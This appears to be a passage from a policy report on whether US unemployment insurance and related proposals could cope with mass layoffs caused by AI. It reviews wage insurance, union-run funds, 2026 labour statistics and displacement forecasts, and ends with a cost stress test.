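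Wage insurance helps workers who would rather start a new job than go back to class by paying part of the difference between their old and new wages. *19 U.S.C. § 2318* created a version within TAA for workers aged 50 and over, under which states paid half the difference for up to two years. Later rules limited a worker's total payments to $10,000 and excluded anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000 a year.

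A customer service representative who went from $820 a week to $600 would get $110 a week and reach the limit after about 91 weeks. The financial analyst on $2,000 a week would get $550 a week in a new job paying $900, but would reach the limit after about 18 weeks. If the new job paid $1,200 a week, the analyst would get nothing, because the salary would be more than $50,000 a year.

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compares people just old enough to qualify for wage insurance with people slightly too young. Eligibility raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years. Over four years, eligible workers earned about $18,000 more, mainly because they returned to work sooner. The paper concludes that the programme paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits.

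This evidence is stronger than the evidence for most retraining, but it comes from people around age 50 who had lost jobs to trade. Wage insurance also doesn't help people who cannot find a job. It could lead some employers to offer lower wages, knowing that the government would make up part of the difference.

The economist Robert Litan has promoted this kind of insurance for a quarter of a century. In 2001 he and Lori Kletzer proposed paying displaced workers half of their lost wages, up to $10,000 a year, from when they found a new job until two years after the layoff, so those who found work sooner would collect for longer. Litan's more recent *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* presents a costed plan for workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

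### Funds and unions

The main alternatives differ in whom they help and in whether they support people before or after they find a job.

| Programme or proposal | Who would get help | What it would provide |
|---|---|---|
| Transition Wages | Workers displaced by technology who retrain | Income support for 26 weeks or up to two years |
| TAA wage insurance (closed to new groups) | Workers aged 50 and over who lost a job to trade and took a lower-paid one | Half the lost wages for two years, up to $10,000 |
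| New York wage insurance bill | Workers who lost a job to automation or AI and took a new one | A wage top-up for up to 104 weeks, up to $10,000 |
| Kletzer and Litan's 2001 plan | Displaced workers in lower-paid jobs | Half the lost wages until two years after the layoff, up to $10,000 a year |
| AI Horizon Fund | Workers, jobseekers and communities | Training, paid work and a stronger safety net |
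| Solidarity Insurance | Workers who choose a union-run fund | Unemployment benefits, job matching and retraining |

Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) includes a trust fund called the AI Horizon Fund. Supporters quoted in it say that a tax on large technology companies would pay for the fund, and that it would support people at every stage of their careers. The fund would finance paid work that leads to a credential. This could suit graduates who can't find entry-level jobs, because they would earn a wage while they learned, but it would need enough employers willing to take them on.

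Another Democrat, Mark Warner of Virginia, would focus on organising the training. His bill, the *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026*, would create a national board to support training and education as employers adopt AI.

*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes letting workers choose between the state's unemployment insurance and a fund run by a government-certified union or other worker organisation. The state would give a union-run fund enough money to cover benefits for the workers who chose it. Employers, workers and the federal government would contribute.

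Hertel-Fernandez argues that unions know which jobs are worth training for and that running the funds would help them recruit members. In a poll by the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, which published the proposal, at least half of voters supported it after hearing arguments on both sides. Employers who oppose unions would probably fight the proposal because it could help unions recruit.

A fund whose members mostly work in call centers could face claims from a large share of them at once if AI spread quickly through the industry. A state fund can usually manage a bad year in one industry because it covers many. The call center fund would need federal money that rose with claims, or an agreement to share losses with other funds.

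## Whether the system could absorb mass layoffs caused by AI

Layoffs and hiring were both low in the US in late 2026. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Employers cut 6,000 more jobs than they added that month. New claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000 in the last week of November, the lowest since May 1969, according to ABC News' *US unemployment claims tumble to 181,000, lowest since 1969* (2026). The labour force has roughly doubled since 1969, so there were fewer claims per worker than there were then.

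These figures show no wave of AI layoffs so far. But none of them records why an employer cut a job, and each would leave out some of the ways AI could reduce employment.

### What the job figures can show about AI

The unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) attributes November's fall in the rate to people leaving the labour force, which has shrunk by a million in a year. The number of people with jobs also fell slightly over the year. If the share of adults working or looking for work had stayed at its November 2025 level, and all the extra people had been looking, unemployment would have been about 5.1%. This is an upper limit, because retirement explains some of the difference. The draft's triggers for extra weeks of benefits have the same weakness, because they use the unemployment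 rate and would not count anyone who had given up looking.

Weekly claims are a better guide to layoffs. *Jobless claims fall to multidecade low* (Brown, 2026) shows that the four-week average of claims has mostly stayed between 200,000 and 240,000 since 2022. It was 194,000 at the end of November. States ask claimants why their jobs ended, but "lack of work" can mean that the employer lost a customer or that it adopted an AI system. Claims also leave out most freelancers and all graduates who were never hired.

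The best-known count of AI layoffs comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 planned job cuts from January to November 2026, 21% of all the cuts they announced, according to International Business Times' *Nearly 700,000 US Job Cuts Were Announced In 2026* (2026). Cuts blamed on AI rose 160% from the same months of 2025 while total announced cuts fell 41%, so some employers may be giving a new reason for cuts they would have made anyway.

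The monthly figures are also erratic. Employers had attributed 112,713 job cuts to AI by the end of July, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). They attributed fewer than 9,000 more to it over the next three months, then 20,992 in November. A few large companies can cause swings of this size.

Layoffs may also come years after they are announced. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, reports that Procter & Gamble plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and employees who lose their jobs in 2029 will not claim benefits until then. Even if every job cut blamed on AI this year had led to an immediate claim, the cuts would have added only about 3,000 claims a week to a normal total of around 200,000.

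Job cuts are spreading beyond technology companies, though. Insurers announced 5,711 in November, more than in any other month on record. Employment in finance, insurance and property has fallen by 129,000 since May 2025. High interest rates could explain part of that fall, so it is weak evidence of job losses from AI.

Research on occupations exposed to AI mostly finds an effect on hiring. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used payroll records to show that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to less exposed work after late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), economists at the AI company Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. They also found that young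 people had become about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation, but that result was barely statistically significant.

The government's unemployment figures by education could easily fail to show this pattern. The rate for people with a bachelor's degree fell from 2.9% to 2.4% over the year to November, but it covers only people aged 25 and over, which leaves out most new graduates.

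### How many jobs forecasters expect AI to displace

In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. With today's labour force, that would mean 17 to 34 million unemployed, compared with 6.9 million now. Amodei knows more than most forecasters about what coming models can do, but he also has a commercial interest in people believing that the models are powerful.

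Economists at Goldman Sachs estimated in August 2025 that widespread use of AI would displace 6% to 7% of US workers, or roughly 10 to 11 million people. They expected unemployment to be only about half a percentage point higher during the transition, because most of these workers would find other jobs.

Goldman's forecast for the number of displaced workers is close to the low end of Amodei's. They disagree more about how quickly those workers would find new jobs, which determines how many weeks of benefits they would need. State agencies could easily handle a million people a year who each spend three months between jobs. But if AI were also taking over the jobs they applied for, many would run out of benefits.

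Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, was more sceptical. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated that employers could profitably automate only about 5% of the tasks in the economy within ten years. AI has become far more capable since then, so he seems to have underestimated what it could do. His estimate of the cost and speed of adoption has held up better, since employers have been slow to replace people even where the software is good.

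### How an AI shock would differ from the pandemic

In April 2020 about 23 million Americans were unemployed, and about 18 million of them said their layoff was temporary. Restaurants and shops almost everywhere had closed within a few weeks, but many claimants went back to their old employers within months.

A worker replaced by software has no job to return to and will probably need benefits for longer than someone temporarily laid off during the pandemic. Many office workers whose jobs are exposed to AI also earn too much for a capped benefit to replace half their wages. Payroll tax revenue recovered once businesses reopened after the pandemic, but if companies permanently employed fewer people, states would have less payroll to tax while paying for longer claims.

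Congress might also respond more slowly. In March 2020 it passed the CARES Act within days of the first jump in claims because the emergency was obvious. If companies eliminated a few thousand jobs each month, lawmakers might never feel the same urgency to act.

However, the losses could come suddenly. An AI company can release a better model to all its customers on the same day. Customers usually take longer to test it and reorganise their work, but a recession could push many of them to do so at the same time. Jaimovich and Siu found in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* that almost all the job losses in routine occupations since the 1980s occurred during downturns. If AI follows this pattern, several years of job losses could occur in a single year of recession.

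State agencies might get more warning of layoffs caused by AI than they did of layoffs in 2020. Federal law generally requires employers with 100 or more workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. Many employers relied on an exception for events they could not foresee when the pandemic began, but a company that plans to replace a department with software would find that exception hard to use. However, the law does not cover many smaller layoffs, and it does not require notice when a company leaves jobs unfilled.

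### A stress test

Suppose AI displaces three million workers, about 1.8% of everyone with a job. If all of them apply for unemployment benefits and half receive $480 a week for 20 weeks, the benefits would cost $14.4 billion. If five times as many workers were displaced, the cost would be $72 billion.

The table adds their claims to the recent average of 194,000 a week. Its figures for the 2026 draft assume that the 75% formula would raise the average payment by half, to $720.

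| People displaced | Period | Extra claims a week | All claims a week | Regular benefits now | Regular benefits under the draft |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 million | One year | 58,000 | 252,000 | $14.4 billion | $21.6 billion |
| 3 million | One quarter | 231,000 | 425,000 | $14.4 billion | $21.6 billion |
| 15 million | One year | 288,000 | 482,000 | $72 billion | $108 billion |
| 15 million | One quarter | 1,154,000 | 1,348,000 | $72 billion | $108 billion |

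The 20-week duration is the least certain assumption. Even in November's job market, 1.9 million people, or 28% of the unemployed, had been looking for work for 27 weeks or more. If everyone who qualified drew 26 weeks of benefits, the cost for three million displaced workers would rise to $18.7 billion.

The cost depends just as much on the share of laid-off workers who receive benefits. If only 26% did, the current rate among all unemployed people, the cost to states would fall to about $7.5 billion, but only because another 720,000 people would receive nothing. Half is a reasonable guess because laid-off workers are more likely to qualify than other unemployed people.

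### Three million displaced workers

If the layoffs were spread over a year, agencies would receive about 252,000 claims a week, almost the same as in June 2023, when the four-week average reached 250,750. Most agencies could process this many. The layoffs would add about 38% to the $38 billion that states paid in fiscal year 2025, an increase that most trust funds could probably cover.

Under present law, the system would first fail to cover everyone who lost work, leaving one and a half million people without benefits. Some would find work quickly and hardly need the money, but others, such as contractors and recent hires, could spend months without an income.

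The Jobseeker Allowance would help many of these people under the draft. If a million of them drew $250 a week for 20 weeks, the allowance would cost the federal government $5 billion. The draft would probably also provide 13 extra weeks of benefits. If each person were out of work for 20 weeks, unemployment would rise to about 4.7%, enough to set off the 0.5-point trigger in the 2025 bill. Current law would add no weeks of benefits in a typical state at that rate.

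State funding would then become the weakest part of the system, especially in California, where employers have announced 20% of the country's job cuts this year. If the state had the same share of the displaced workers, 600,000 Californians would lose their jobs. Paying half of them the state's average benefit of $375 a week for 20 weeks would cost $2.25 billion, or about $3.4 billion if the draft raised payments by half. The state would have to add this to its existing debt. Claimants would still get paid, but employers would pay higher federal taxes for longer.

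If three million people lost their jobs in a single quarter, weekly claims would more than double to 425,000. States received over 600,000 a week in early 2009, so the national total would be manageable, but individual states could face much worse pressure. If 250,000 of the layoffs hit a state that normally gets 4,000 claims a week, its workload would be almost six times the usual level for three months. After years of low claims, such a state would have few examiners to spare, so processing would fail there first under either version of the law.

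Elsewhere, the first problem under present law would be how long benefits last. Unemployment could reach about 5.8%, well below the 6.5% that triggers extra weeks of benefits in states with the easier test. A Florida worker laid off in January would run out of benefits in April. In states that pay for 26 weeks, workers still unemployed would run out between July and September, when many others from the same wave of layoffs would be competing for the same jobs.

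The draft would give all of them at least 39 weeks of benefits, so claims processing would become the first weakness in most states. Many people denied regular benefits would then apply for the Jobseeker Allowance, which would require up to 1.5 million more decisions.

### Fifteen million displaced workers

Fifteen million layoffs over a year would bring in about 482,000 claims a week, roughly what states handle in a severe recession. Payments would be late in some places, but most agencies could keep working. It is much harder to believe that people would find new jobs after 20 weeks with so many others looking. If none of those laid off had found work by the end of the year, the unemployment rate would be about 12.8%, within the range Amodei gave.

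Under present law, the system would fail first by ending benefits too soon. In most states, benefits would last no more than 46 weeks, even with the easier test. Someone laid off in January with no prospect of returning to the same occupation could run out of benefits before Christmas.

The draft would cover such a person for up to 78 weeks, which would shift the strain to funding. Regular benefits alone would cost states $108 billion more than they normally pay. At the start of 2020, state trust funds held roughly $75 billion in total. Most states would therefore have to borrow, and employers still in business would face years of higher taxes.

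The federal government would owe even more. If half of the 7.5 million recipients drew all 52 weeks of extended benefits, those benefits would cost about $140 billion. Paying the Jobseeker Allowance to five million people for 20 weeks would add $25 billion. Together, states and the federal government would spend around $273 billion, or about 40% of what the temporary federal programmes paid out during the pandemic. The United States could afford this once, but if AI displaced as many people again the following year, Congress would have to find a permanent source of revenue much larger than the data center tax.

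If all fifteen million lost their jobs in one quarter, claims processing would be the first part of the system to fail, with or without the draft's changes. Agencies would get about 1.35 million claims a week for three months, which is around a fifth of the number in the worst week of April 2020 but nearly twice the pre-pandemic record. Replacing old software and adding online forms would help with simple claims, which could include most of those from workers laid off by large companies. Severance pay would complicate many of the other claims, because some states delay or reduce benefits for people who receive it.

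### Repairing unemployment insurance first

The Economic Policy Institute wants Congress to strengthen unemployment insurance so that it can "meet any scenario". Its recommendations include larger and longer payments, wider eligibility, better data systems, and weaker incentives for employers to keep former staff off benefits. It warns that a separate programme for AI would need its own resources and could be vulnerable whenever Congress had to renew it, as Trade Adjustment Assistance was in 2022.

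The main advantage of this approach is that it does not depend on predicting how many jobs AI will eliminate. If AI eliminates few, the repairs will still help in the next ordinary recession. Most of the extra weeks of benefits would cost nothing until unemployment rose, and nobody would have to prove that AI had caused a particular job loss.

The stress test supports much of this case, because most claimants in the smaller shocks would need better coverage and longer benefits. But Wyden's version neglects the agencies. In a fast shock, a higher benefit that arrives four months late would help a family less than today's benefit paid on time.

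### When jobs do not come back

Equitable Growth argues that sweeping job losses from AI in the near future would require policies besides unemployment insurance. The weekly benefit stops when a person finds work, even if the new job pays half as much. Recipients must also keep looking for jobs, which makes little sense if employers no longer want anyone in their occupation. Adding weeks of benefits only postpones the problem, since in the largest case above, someone could receive them for a year and a half and still be no closer to a new career.

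The argument is convincing for the workers it describes, but it does not settle what the other policies should be. Wage insurance would help only those who found a job, and no one has shown that training works for millions of people at once. If most displaced workers could not find any job for years, the country would need a long-term income programme, and neither unemployment insurance nor Transition Wages is designed to be one.

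These policies would also take time to reach people. A laid-off worker needs rent money in the first month, before choosing a training course or accepting a job with a lower salary. Unemployment insurance is the only programme that already has wage records and payment systems in every state, so even a government planning for permanent displacement would need it to work.

### Waiting for clearer evidence

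One argument against expanding benefits now is based on the job figures. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that there is no sign in the data of AI replacing workers en masse. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, quoted by Rainey, thinks the economy is at or very near full employment. Earlier machines also took over many tasks without causing lasting mass unemployment, because cheaper products and new kinds of work created other jobs.

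Under the draft, states would immediately start paying roughly $19 billion a year more for regular benefits, even if AI never displaced anyone. Some unemployed people would also take longer to return to work. If Congress waited until it knew who was losing jobs, it could design a better programme. Rules written for call center agents in 2027, for example, might not suit graduates or accountants who need help in 2030.

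This is a good argument against treating today's layoffs as proof that the 75% formula is urgent, but a much weaker one for delaying improvements to the state agencies. As 2020 showed, a state cannot train examiners or replace its software in the month when claims start to rise. The low number of claims in 2026 gives agencies time to do both, which would cost little compared with the benefits proposed in the draft.

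Congress could therefore separate the parts of the plan by when they cost money. It could now pay for reserve staff and test state systems with several times the normal number of claims. It could also pass the triggers for extra weeks of benefits, with a safeguard against switching them on in a strong job market. The higher weekly benefit and the Jobseeker Allowance would cost a lot every year, and lawmakers would have to justify them mainly by what they do for people who are unemployed today.
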